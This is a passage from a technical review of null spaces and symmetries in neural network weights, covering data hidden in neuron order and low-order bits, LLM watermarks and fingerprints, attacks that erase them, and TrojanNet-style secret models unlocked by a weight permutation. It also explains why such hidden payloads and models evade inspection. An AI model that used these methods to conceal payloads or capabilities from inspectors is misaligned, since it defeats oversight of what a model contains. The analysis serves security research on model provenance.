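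For practical use, Bushnaq and colleagues drop the limit and evaluate the same expression at a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The count then depends on the tolerance. For their example $c^2w^2+w^4$, it is 1 well below $\varepsilon = c^4$ and ½ well above it. (They print the crossover as $c^{1/4}$, but the two terms are equal at $w=c$, where each is $c^4$.)

The gap between the Hessian's rank and the effective count can be very large. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a "student" network that learns to reproduce a smaller "teacher". Each neuron squares its preactivation, and the output is the average of the squares. One simulation has 10,000 inputs, six student neurons and three teacher neurons, so the student has 60,000 weights. At a perfect solution, the paper's formulas give 30,003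 zero eigenvalues. Only 12 of these belong to directions along the surface of perfect solutions, which are all rotations of one another. Along the other 29,991, the student's output changes with the square of the step, so the loss rises with the fourth power. The Hessian has rank 29,997, but the effective parameter count comes to about 45,000. Treating every zero eigenvalue as storage space would overestimate the number of exactly free dimensions by a factor of 2,500.

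### A complete spectrum for a small network

Few trained networks are small enough for anyone to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, did so for a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each time step. The network has 64 neurons and 4,611 weights and is trained to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three input channels. They trained five copies from different random starts and computed the Hessian of the behavioral loss, up to a constant factor.

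They summarize each spectrum by its participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues. This ratio equals $m$ if $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The average over the five networks was 23.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A few directions therefore account for most of the curvature, but the other 4,588 or so need not be inert. A spectrum with 23 eigenvalues of 1 and 4,588 of 0.0001 would have a participation ratio of about 24, even though none of its eigenvalues is zero.

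The measured eigenvalues span nine orders of magnitude and fall off gradually, with no clear gap between sharp and flat directions. The number of directions that count as flat therefore depends almost entirely on the cutoff.

| Cutoff, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Directions below it | Share of all weights | Largest rise in loss for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 1,701 | 36.9% | $5.4\times10^{-7}$ |
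| $10^{-6}$ | 2,896 | 62.8% | $5.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3,684 | 79.9% | $5.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | 4,145 | 89.9% | $5.4\times10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | 4,418 | 95.8% | $5.4\times10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-2}$ | 4,565 | 99.0% | $5.4\times10^{-2}$ |

*Medians over the five networks; the last column uses the quadratic approximation.*

For comparison, training stopped once the average squared error was below $5\times10^{-5}$. At least 64 of the flat directions are exact symmetries, because the network adds two bias vectors and only their sum affects the output. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the rest. Each trial produces 300 output numbers, so 16 trials already impose more conditions than the network has weights.

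Huang and colleagues also moved along the flat directions, correcting small errors as they went and recomputing the Hessian when necessary. In a vision transformer with 22 million weights, they held the outputs on 512 images nearly fixed while steering the activations away from the original ones. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by their similarity measure, an untrained network's activations resembled the original ones more than the new activations did. With 1,000 scores per image, the 512 images impose at most 512,000 conditions on the 22 million weights, so about 98% of the weight directions have no first-order effect on the outputs for those images, regardless of what the network has learned.

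A separate run on labeled images compared networks whose activations had moved equally far from the original. The top prediction stayed the same on 99.3% of the images when all the scores were held fixed, 87.5% when only the loss on each image was, and 79.3% when only the average loss was. Moving the weights along a direction that is flat for the training loss can therefore change about one prediction in five.

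The altered recurrent networks kept an accuracy of at least 99% on normal trials, but some failed before the original did as the input signals became unusually weak, strong or rare.

In image classifiers, the share of flat directions grew with width and shrank as the number of classes increased. This suggests that large models have many flat directions, although nobody can compute a full spectrum for a model with billions of weights.

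### Activation ranks in Llama and Qwen

Counting how many dimensions the activations use takes less computation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They collected activations on 200 prompts at three depths, computed the covariance matrix and counted its singular values above 0.01.

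| Model | Width | Rank at ¼, ½ and ¾ depth | Unused share these ranks imply | Unused share that 200 vectors guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4,096 | 57, 59, 63 | 98.5–98.6% | at least 95.1% |
| Qwen | 2,048 | 139, 127, 116 | 93.2–94.3% | at least 90.2% |

The last column gives the main reason for caution. The covariance of 200 vectors has rank at most 200. If Venkatesh and Kurapath took one vector per prompt, as their definition of the activation at the final token suggests, most of the apparent null space would have been there even if the activations filled every dimension evenly. The informative part of the result is that the ranks fell below 200. (The paper itself prints unused shares of about 94% for Llama and 86% to 88% for Qwen, which match a width of 1,000 instead of the models' actual widths.)

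The cutoff of 0.01 is also arbitrary, because it does not scale with the activations. Multiplying the whole residual stream by 10 barely changes the outputs of a model with RMSNorm, since normalization removes the factor, but it multiplies every singular value of the covariance by 100, so more directions would pass the cutoff. A more convincing measurement would use many more token vectors than the model has dimensions, and set the cutoff by the effect on the outputs.

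A direction that the activations don't use can still affect the output if something pushes the activations along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions to steering vectors, which are vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior. Across the two models and five traits, the random directions moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as the steering vectors did. At the middle layer of Llama, a random direction lies almost entirely in the supposed null space. These results suggest that the unused directions can affect the scores, although Venkatesh and Kurapath describe them as having no measurable effect. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the unused activation directions coincide with the null space of the Jacobian.

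The low ranks therefore show that the weights that read from those directions could change without affecting the model's outputs on these 200 prompts. Later layers might still respond to activity along those directions, and changing the weights might affect outputs on a larger body of text.

### What training leaves in unused directions

Plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix only by sums of the products in the gradient formula. If the training data never use an activation direction, the weights that read from it receive no update and keep their random starting values. In a related result, Bocchi and colleagues prove that their student network, trained without weight decay and in the limit of small learning rates, ends at the perfect solution closest to its random start. Its position along the solution surface then reflects the initialization and carries no additional information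 about the task.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately. The rescaled update can have a component in a direction where the gradient has none, so some by-product of the data may accumulate there. But this component does not affect the loss, so training does not push it toward a useful function.

Weight decay shrinks these leftovers. Bushnaq and colleagues note that rotating a layer's coordinates does not change the sum of its squared weights, so the penalty shrinks an unused combination of weights just as it shrinks a single unused weight. The speed depends on the training schedule. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99997, which leaves about 5% of it after 100,000 steps.

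A direction that only rare inputs use is a different matter. Suppose that the data favor a weight value $w_0$, that the average squared activation is $q$, and that the penalty is $\mu w^2$. Minimizing $q(w-w_0)^2+\mu w^2$ gives

$$w = \frac{q}{q+\mu}\,w_0.$$

If one input in a million uses the direction, with an activation of 1, then $q=10^{-6}$. A penalty of $\mu=10^{-7}$ leaves 91% of the weight, and a penalty of $10^{-5}$ leaves 9%. Weight decay can therefore remove weights that no input uses while preserving a skill that a few inputs need.

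Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use Bayesian statistics, where training yields a distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Using a local approximation, they show that along directions with no first-order effect on the training outputs, the spread after seeing the data equals the prior's spread. The data therefore add no information about these directions, which agrees with the argument from gradients. But weights sampled from this distribution vary along these directions as widely as under the prior, so weight decay shrinks them to zero only when training looks for the single best setting. The experiments used small networks, and redundancy between neurons became more common as the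 networks grew.

There is little direct evidence from language models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reduces memorization by pruning weights according to the curvature of the loss. It estimates curvature with K-FAC, an approximation that combines statistics of a layer's activations and gradients, the two factors in the formula above. The edited model still recited 16.1% of a set of historical quotations, compared with 60.0% for a competing method, BSN, at a similar perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). Pruning based on an ordinary matrix decomposition, without curvature, reduced recitation to 17.5%, so curvature added little on this test.

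This suggests that training stores some memorized text in parts of the weights that pruning can separate from more general abilities. The right prompt makes the model output this text, so it is not inert. It is closer to what the formula for rare inputs predicts than to text stored in an unused direction.

### Functions hidden in a null space

Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), in *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, show how much an exact null space could hold in principle. They consider a two-layer network with a continuum of neurons, one for every combination of incoming weights $a$ and bias $b$:

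$$S[\gamma](x) = \int \gamma(a,b)\,\sigma(a\cdot x-b)\,da\,db.$$

Here $\gamma$ gives the outgoing weight of each neuron. The output is linear in $\gamma$, so adding any $\gamma_0$ with $S[\gamma_0]=0$ doesn't change the function. These null components are the "ghosts" of the title. Sonoda and colleagues describe all of them and prove that they can encode a sequence of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ if the sum of the functions' squared norms is finite. The network still computes its visible function $f_0$. Replacing the activation function $\sigma$ with a suitable alternative makes the same weights compute $f_1$, and other replacements give the remaining functions.

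The replacement activation function serves as an external readout. Sonoda and colleagues also give a method that keeps $\sigma$ and adds a term to $\gamma$ so that the network computes $f_1$. But that term is built from the difference $f_1-f_0$, so whoever adds it must already have $f_1$ or have extracted it from the weights. Adding the term would have the same effect in a network with no ghost.

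Finite networks can approximate ghosts, though a given finite set of neurons may have no exact ones. With $N$ neurons and a fixed total size of the outgoing weights, the output can be as small as a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, so making the network four times as wide halves the bound on the error. In a numerical test with tanh neurons, a ghost built from a sine wave of height 1 produced an output with a root-mean-square size of 0.0011.

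Sonoda and colleagues leave open whether a learning algorithm would produce ghosts that later become readable. Their geometry makes this look unlikely in the simplest case. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $\gamma$ is perpendicular to the ghosts, so gradient descent on $\gamma$ alone would leave any ghost unchanged. The smallest $\gamma$ that computes a given function contains no ghost, so a penalty on the size of $\gamma$ would remove one. Neither argument is conclusive for real networks, because practical training also changes the incoming weights, and weight decay penalizes individual weights instead of $\gamma$. Still, the theorem only shows how much ghosts can hold, which is no reason to expect training by itself to put anything there.

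Someone who edits the weights directly can write to a null space without training, and later training may not undo the edit. Huang and colleagues moved recurrent networks along flat directions, then resumed plain gradient descent for 8,000 steps. The weights shifted only slightly, and the properties they had steered stayed as they had set them. Weight decay would not necessarily undo the edit in a short fine-tuning run either. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1%.

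## Storing data and watermarks in weights that do not affect outputs

Ordinary training largely preserves edits along inert directions, so people can store data there. A payload needs as much room as possible, while a watermark can be a few dozen bytes long but must stay readable after someone fine-tunes, compresses or deliberately alters the model.

### What the order of neurons can hold

The order of $n$ different rows can carry $\log_2 n!$ bits, because there are $n!$ orders to choose from. Three rows have six orders, which is enough for two whole bits with two orders left over. For larger numbers, Stirling's approximation gives

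$$\log_2 n! \approx n\log_2 n - n\log_2 e + \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi n).$$

The residual stream of Mistral 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the three terms give about 49,152 − 5,909 + 7 = 43,250 bits. This is 5.4 KB, or about 10.6 bits per coordinate.

The whole network shares one residual stream order, so its bits count only once. Most of the capacity comes from the feed-forward layers, each of which has its own neuron order. In Mistral 7B, the order of the 14,336 neurons in one layer can encode 177,267 bits, and 32 layers can encode about 5.67 million. Adding the residual stream gives 5,715,794 bits, or 714 KB. Wood and Stringer calculate the same total for several other models.

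| Model | Groups of neurons | Neurons per group | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 22 | 5,632 | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 14,336 | 714 KB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 3.8 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 12.0 MB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 768 | 2,880 | 2.8 MB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,608 | 2,880 | 16.7 MB |

GPT-OSS-120B can store more data in the order of its neurons than Llama 3.1 405B can, although it has less than a third as many weights. It has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers, and the neurons within each expert can be reordered separately. Reordering the experts themselves would add only about 3 KB.

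These amounts are tiny compared with the models. Mistral's 7 billion weights take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, so the 714 KB that the order of its neurons can store is about 1/20,000 of the model's size, though that is enough for a small program. Wood and Stringer filled all of this space with an animated image and recovered the file exactly. The model containing the image predicted the same top token as the original at 98.7% of positions, about as often as a randomly reordered copy does. Wood and Stringer did not use rotations or scaling, so exact symmetries may be able to store more than they reported.

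### What the low-order bits can hold

A payload can also replace the least significant bits of each weight. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the fraction. Overwriting the last 20 bits leaves three bits of the fraction, so the weight can change by up to an eighth of its value. Unlike a symmetry, this changes the network's outputs, so the capacity depends on how much change people are willing to accept.

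In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) trained ten models to sort malicious programs into ten families, then overwrote more and more low-order bits of their weights with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They defined the capacity per weight as one bit less than the number of overwritten bits that caused a 1% drop in accuracy. An earlier paper, *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports a similar test that included a transformer, which is in the last row below.

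| Model | Weights | Spare bits out of 32 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,560 | 22 | 7 KB |
| Support vector machine | 26,703 | 27 | 90 KB |
| Small fully connected network | 34,148 | 19 | 81 KB |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1.1 million | 24 | 3.4 MB |
| InceptionV3, retrained layers | 2.1 million | 25 | 6.6 MB |
| InceptionV3, original layers | 21.8 million | 14 | 38.2 MB |
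| Transformer | 175.7 million | 24 | 527 MB |

(For the transformer, the paper prints a total of 3.92 GB, which is the number of bits and not of bytes.)

The number of spare bits depends on the accuracy threshold. The fully connected network appears in both papers with the same starting accuracy of 84.2%. It has 19 spare bits if accuracy must fall by less than 1%, and 21 if accuracy only has to stay above 80%.

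The task was also easy for some of these models. The transformer classified every test program correctly, even with 24 bits of each weight overwritten. Those bits include the whole fraction and the last bit of the exponent, so the model needed only the sign and approximate size of each weight. A language model would probably need more precision, but neither paper tested one. The 14-bit figure for InceptionV3's original layers, which were trained on a large collection of photographs, may be a better guide for networks trained on harder tasks.

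Most language models no longer have these spare bits because the bfloat16 format keeps only the first 16 bits of a 32-bit number. This removes 16 of the low-order bits that the experiments overwrote. A model with 20 spare bits per weight would have four left, and one with 14 would have none. Four bits in each of 7 billion weights would still hold 3.5 GB, nearly 5,000 times the capacity of Mistral's neuron order, if the model could tolerate the change.

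The same spare precision is useful for compression. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) applied the 1% threshold to nine image models with 8 million to 138 million weights, then stored the weights with fewer bits. This reduced energy use in almost every case. Compression also removes the room for a payload, and developers have an incentive to compress models because it makes them cheaper to run.

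### A payload needs a reader

A payload hidden in the order of the neurons or in the low-order bits of the weights does nothing unless separate software extracts it. For someone who downloads a model, the danger therefore comes from code that arrives with the weights or reaches the computer some other way. A recipient who wants the payload, such as someone smuggling data out of a company, would run the extraction software on purpose.

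Antivirus programs look for suspicious sequences of bytes, but a payload stored as an ordering contains no such sequence until someone reconstructs it. Wood and Stringer know of no general scanner that could do this reconstruction. They also ask whether someone who has only the altered model could tell that it contains a message.

Whether an inspector can detect a message depends on whether they know the reference order from which the sender counts. In the three-row example, a two-bit message uses four of the six possible orders, so a model with one of the other two cannot contain a message in this scheme. A model with one of the four might contain a message or might have that order by chance. An inspector who knows the reference order can rule out a message in some models, but cannot prove from the order alone that a model has been altered. If the reference order depends on a secret key,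 every order is equally likely and the inspector learns nothing.

This argument assumes that training does not favor some orders over others. Wood and Stringer know of no such preference, but they did not test for one. The argument also assumes that the inspector has no copy of the original model, since a direct comparison would reveal the reordering.

Pruning or quantization destroys messages stored this way because it changes the values needed to recognize each row. An earlier method, MaleficNet, spreads its payload over many weights and adds error correction. This helps the payload survive fine-tuning and pruning, but the method changes the network's function.

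### An early watermark, added during training

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first watermark for neural networks. It goes into one layer of an image classifier. The layer consists of many filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. The owner averages the filters and writes the result as a list of numbers $w$. A secret matrix $X$ then turns the list into bits:

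$$b_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}w_i \ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To make these bits spell out a chosen message, the owner adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R,\qquad E_R = -\sum_j\bigl(b_j\log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\bigr),$$

where $E_0$ is the ordinary loss and $y_j$ is the sum for bit $j$, squeezed to a value between 0 and 1 by the sigmoid function. The penalty is small when every sum has the right sign. Training therefore looks for weights that do the task well and also give the right message.

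In one experiment, Uchida and colleagues used a random matrix to store 256 bits in a layer whose averaged filters had 576 numbers. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images and an unmarked one 8.04%, a difference too small to matter. They also tried storing each bit in a single weight or in the difference between two weights, which gave slightly higher error rates of 8.21% and 8.37%. With a random matrix, each bit depends a little on all 576 numbers, and training has many ways to adjust them so that every bit is stored correctly.

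The marked and unmarked networks computed different functions with nearly the same accuracy, so this watermark uses flat directions of the training loss, not exact symmetries. It remained intact after fine-tuning and after pruning 65% of the weights.

If the owner draws $X$ at random, an unrelated network matches each bit with probability ½, so it would match all 256 with probability about $10^{-77}$. But a match only counts as evidence if the owner committed to $X$ in advance. Reversing the signs in one row of $X$ reverses the corresponding bit, so anyone could afterward construct a matrix that extracts any desired message from any network.

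Uchida and colleagues averaged over the filters so that reordering them, which does not change the network's function, would not affect the message. But the averaged list still has separate entries for each input channel. Reordering the neurons of the previous layer reorders those entries, and the secret matrix then gives different bits.

### Choosing among equivalent copies

Fernandez and colleagues use the symmetries as a watermark. For each layer, the owner draws 256 random transformations that leave the function unchanged, such as 256 neuron orders, and applies one of them. The choice stores one byte. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, permuting both the attention heads and the feed-forward neurons stores 64 bytes. Scaling stores another 64, and rotating the queries and keys stores 32. Each customer's copy gets a different random identifier. The method needs no training,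 and applying the permutations to this model took 3.5 seconds on ordinary processors.

To read each byte from a leaked copy, the owner applies each of the 256 transformations to the original weights and chooses the one whose result is closest to the leaked weights by squared difference. The owner then compares the recovered bytes with the list of customers' identifiers.

Some bytes may be wrong, so Fernandez and colleagues calculate how likely a match is by chance. If the mark has $m$ bytes and $s$ of them are wrong, the probability that an unrelated model would match one given identifier at least this well is

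$$q = \sum_{j=m-s}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{m-j}.$$

The probability that an unrelated model matches at least one of $N$ customers' identifiers is $1-(1-q)^N$, where $q$ is the probability that it matches a given one. Eight correct bytes out of 64 give $q\approx 2\times10^{-10}$, so the probability for 100 customers is about $2\times10^{-8}$. With 32 correct bytes, $q$ is about $10^{-59}$. The calculation needs no assumptions about what unrelated models look like, because the owner chose the identifiers at random.

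Fernandez and colleagues then measured how many bytes survived various changes to the model. Their faster search compares only 100 rows of each matrix. Results from the full search, which takes about 20 minutes, are in parentheses where they also report them.

| Mark | Random noise | 3-bit quantization | Pruning half the weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
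| Query-key rotations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaling | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

Even at the lowest figures, far more bytes are correct than the test requires. This is plausible because a wrong neuron order puts an unrelated number in almost every position, while fine-tuning or rounding changes each weight by much less. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a single model trained for three passes over the data, while the others are averages over 100 marked copies.

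### Why another symmetry can erase the mark

A thief can also reorder neurons without changing the network's outputs. If a thief tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the toy network's two neurons, an owner who stored a bit in their order will read a random bit. In a large model, randomly reordering all the neurons takes almost no compute and leaves each stored byte with a 1-in-256 chance of being right.

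The owner could not recover the message by lining up the neurons of the leaked copy with those of the original, because the message was the difference between the two orders. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Combining several kinds of symmetry protects against a thief who knows only some of them. If the thief knows them all, the owner could still show that the model is an unauthorized copy, but not which customer leaked it.

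Reordering a network's neurons does not erase a watermark stored in the values of the weights, but the owner no longer knows where to look for it. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposes a fix. The owner constructs inputs on which the neurons respond in recognizable ways, uses the responses to restore the original order, and then reads the watermark as usual. This worked in the paper's experiments.

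Changing the number of neurons is harder to undo. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) add "dummy neurons", which have no effect on the output for any input. The simplest kind has outgoing weights of zero, but these are easy to spot. Splitting one neuron into two is harder to spot. For example, the toy network's first neuron, which has an outgoing weight of 2, can be replaced by two copies with outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5 without changing the output. Groups of new neurons can also cancel one another out. Rescaling and shuffling then make the added neurons resemble the original ones.

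The layer now has a different shape, so the owner's secret matrix may no longer fit, and even if it does, it multiplies the wrong numbers. Yan and colleagues tested the attack on nine published watermarks that are read from the weights or activations. It reduced verification to the level of chance for all nine, and the models worked as well as before. The attack needed no training, data or knowledge of the watermark. They also developed a way to find and delete the dummy neurons, but this restored the watermark only if the owner still had the original marked model.

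### Marks tied to what symmetries preserve

A watermark could avoid these attacks by using quantities that the symmetries do not change, such as the product of an attention head's query and key matrices. Inserting a matrix $G$ and its inverse between the two does not change their product. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build a watermark on this product in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*.

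The mark itself goes into the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token. From the query-key product and the embeddings of some chosen tokens, the owner calculates a matrix $A$. The owner then selects 50 other places in the embedding matrix and adjusts some of the numbers there so that

$$A M^{\mathsf T} = 0,$$

where $M$ contains the selected rows with their entries rearranged by a secret key. Each customer has a different key. In a marked model, the right key should give values close to zero, and a wrong key should give ordinary random-looking values.

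Reordering the residual stream would disturb this calculation, because it rearranges the columns of the embedding matrix. Guo and colleagues therefore first restore the original order by comparing the suspect model's embeddings with the original ones using cosine similarity. So the scheme is only partly based on invariants, and the owner has to keep the original weights. This matching would not undo a general rotation of the residual stream, because a rotation mixes the coordinates. The owner would first have to work out the rotation from the two embedding matrices, which should be possible because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has coordinates.

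At each of the 50 places, the test ranks the value from the customer's key against the values from random keys. A place counts as a hit if the customer's value is among the 20% closest to what a mark would produce, and 30 hits are enough to identify the customer. A wrong key has a 20% chance of a hit at each place. If the places are independent, it reaches 30 hits with a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$, so the chance of any false match among 100,000 customers is about 0.007%.

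Guo and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B:

- **Quantization.** Detection stayed at 100% with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, except for Gemma at 4 bits in the version for many customers, where it fell to 84%.
- **Pruning.** Detection was close to 100% with 10% of the neurons removed. It declined at higher rates, but the models' accuracy also dropped sharply once pruning went beyond 30%.
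- **Fine-tuning.** After training on up to 100,000 examples, about 80% of places still counted as hits, or about 70% for Gemma.
- **Collusion.** When several customers averaged their copies, the marks became harder to read with each additional copy. With one choice of settings, the owner could still identify all eight customers who had combined their copies of Llama.

The changes to the embeddings barely affected performance. Llama's average over ten benchmarks was 65.56 before marking and about 65.58 after it.

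Guo and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, their 99.96% success rate after fine-tuning. It is the probability of at least 30 hits in 50 independent attempts, each with an 80% chance of a hit. The attempts are probably not independent, since they all depend on the same matrix $A$ and the same fine-tuning run. If a fine-tuning run lowered the hit rate to 60%, the same formula would give a success rate of 56%. For Gemma, they lowered the requirement to 28 hits, which gives a success rate of 98.77% but raises the chance of accusing a wrong customer among 100,000 to 0.2%.

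The scheme also assumes that the thief doesn't have the unmarked model. This assumption is reasonable for a company that sells copies of a private model. If the unmarked model is public, as it is for the three models in the experiments, a thief can replace the marked embeddings with the original ones.

### Fingerprints that nobody had to insert

Quantities that symmetries preserve can also identify a model that has no watermark. Such a quantity is called a fingerprint, and the weights have it simply as a result of training.

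The query-key product gives a simple example. Suppose that a head has one coordinate, the stream has two, and the query and key weights are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Their product is

$$W_QW_K^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 6 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves this matrix unchanged. Swapping the two coordinates of the stream rearranges it into rows (2, 6) and (1, 3), but its singular value, $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$, stays the same. In a real model, each head has a longer list of singular values. Once the normalization gains have been absorbed into the matrices, no rotation or reordering of the stream changes that list, and neither does any permitted matrix inserted between query and key. Reordering the heads only changes which list comes first. (With query-key normalization, the overall scale of each list is also arbitrary.)

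Comparing these lists could show that one model derives from another even after someone has shuffled all its weights. Fernandez and colleagues say it is still possible to conclude that a model is an unauthorized copy after its watermark has been erased, and this comparison is one way to do so. But every customer's copy has the same fingerprint, so the comparison cannot identify who leaked one.

Comparing lists also requires measurements that a random identifier does not need, because a random identifier's false-positive rate is already known. Two lists never match exactly after fine-tuning, so someone has to choose a threshold for how close counts as a match. Choosing it requires measuring how much the lists differ between separately trained models, and how much they change when people fine-tune, merge or compress a single model.

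A fingerprint based on weights may be harder to disturb than one based on activations. When Huang and colleagues steered a vision transformer along flat directions, its activations changed far more than its weights did. Small weight changes have little effect on singular values, so the singular values of the weights would probably still have matched the original model's. A thief could train the model further to change the weights more. A thief could also use distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the old one's outputs. The new network need not share any weights with the original, so neither a weight fingerprint nor a mark in the weights would carry over, but the thief would have to pay for the training.

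### A watermark that the network computes

Detecting any of the marks described so far requires inspecting the weights. *Hufu* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a mark that appears in the network's outputs when its inputs are secretly shuffled. The method fine-tunes a transformer on ordinary samples, but rearranges the coordinates of each embedding vector with a secret permutation $P$ before the first layer. It then undoes the permutation on the output and uses a secret decoder to turn the result into a vector that only the owner knows. To verify ownership, the owner feeds in shuffled embeddings and checks whether the decoder produces that vector.

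Xu and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers and on the language models BERT and GPT-2. Adding the mark took only a few minutes, and they could extract it from every marked model. The models performed about as well as before on their usual tasks. The mark is inert on normal inputs but can be triggered by shuffled embeddings, which ordinary text does not produce. Reading it requires putting vectors directly into the model, which a text-only service does not allow.

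The method works because shuffling the inputs has the same effect as shuffling the weights. If $Z$ is a list of embedding vectors, $\theta$ the stored weights and $P(\theta)$ the rearranged weights, then

$$F(ZP,\,\theta)\,P^{-1} = F(Z,\,P(\theta)).$$

On the left side of the equation, the stored weights process shuffled inputs, and the owner unshuffles the result. On the right side, rearranged weights process ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning on shuffled inputs therefore trains a second network made of the same numbers in a different arrangement. In *Hufu*, this second network only has to produce an identifying vector, but the equation would still hold if the network had learned a more useful task.

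## Capabilities unlocked by rearranging the weights

A second arrangement of a network's weights can hold a separate skill as well as a watermark. For a skill, the key specifies a permutation that is not a symmetry, so applying it changes the function the network computes. In an ordinary network such a change only does damage, so someone has to train both arrangements.

Rearranging whole neurons can change a network's output if the neurons move to another layer. Consider a network with a residual stream of one number and two layers of one neuron each. Neuron A adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to the stream, and neuron B adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$. If A comes first, it raises an input of 2 to 4, and B then raises it to 5. If the neurons are swapped, B adds nothing to the 2, and A raises it to 4. If both neurons were in the same layer, both would receive the original 2, so swapping them would have no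 effect.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage by swapping randomly chosen attention heads and neurons in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Rearranging 5% of the weights lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 74.7% to 50.8%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the model lost about half its advantage over guessing.

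### TrojanNet

The idea of training both arrangements comes from *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020), which presents TrojanNet as a way to smuggle a model. In the paper's scenario, an industrial spy trains a network for a harmless public task and hides a proprietary model in the same weights. The company releases the network, and an accomplice with the key extracts the proprietary model.

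TrojanNet moves individual weights instead of whole neurons. The key seeds a generator that produces a pseudo-random permutation $\pi$ for each layer, so the accomplice needs only a few hundred bits or a password. If $w$ stands for the weights and $w_\pi$ for the rearranged weights, training minimizes

$$L(w) = L_{\text{public}}(w) + L_{\text{secret}}(w_\pi).$$

Each weight receives one gradient from its position in the public network and another from its position in the secret one. The two networks have no features in common even though they use the same weight values, because a weight that helps detect an edge in one may be in an unrelated position in the other.

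Guo, Wu and Weinberger tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier, using the datasets CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs).

| Accuracy | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 94.45% | 75.14% | 97.94% | 97.61% |
| One set of weights, four arrangements | 93.83% | 74.89% | 97.73% | 97.52% |

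These networks stored separate normalization statistics for each arrangement, so anyone who inspected them could count the hidden tasks. A kind of normalization that needs no stored statistics avoids this, but holding all four tasks then reduced accuracy more, from 93.35% to 90.04% on CIFAR10.

An inspector who suspects a particular secret task could look for a permutation that makes the network good at it. Guo, Wu and Weinberger prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. This does not establish their conclusion that detection is infeasible, because the theorem concerns the hardest cases. An inspector might have an easier time with a particular network, or find some trace in the weights without recovering the permutation.

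A worse problem with the search is that it would succeed even on networks with nothing hidden in them. Guo, Wu and Weinberger trained one network on CIFAR100 and another on CIFAR10, then rearranged the weights of the first to match the second as closely as possible. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR10, compared with 92.84% for a network trained to hold both tasks.

A freely chosen permutation can hold a great deal of information. A ResNet50 layer with 36,864 weights has enough orderings to encode about 506,000 bits, or 13.7 bits per weight. That is enough to specify another network's weights fairly precisely, in which case the information that defines the second model is really in the permutation. A deliberately hidden model instead has a short key that generates its permutation. To prove that such a model exists, an inspector would have to find this key of a few hundred bits,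 which a good cryptographic generator makes impractical.

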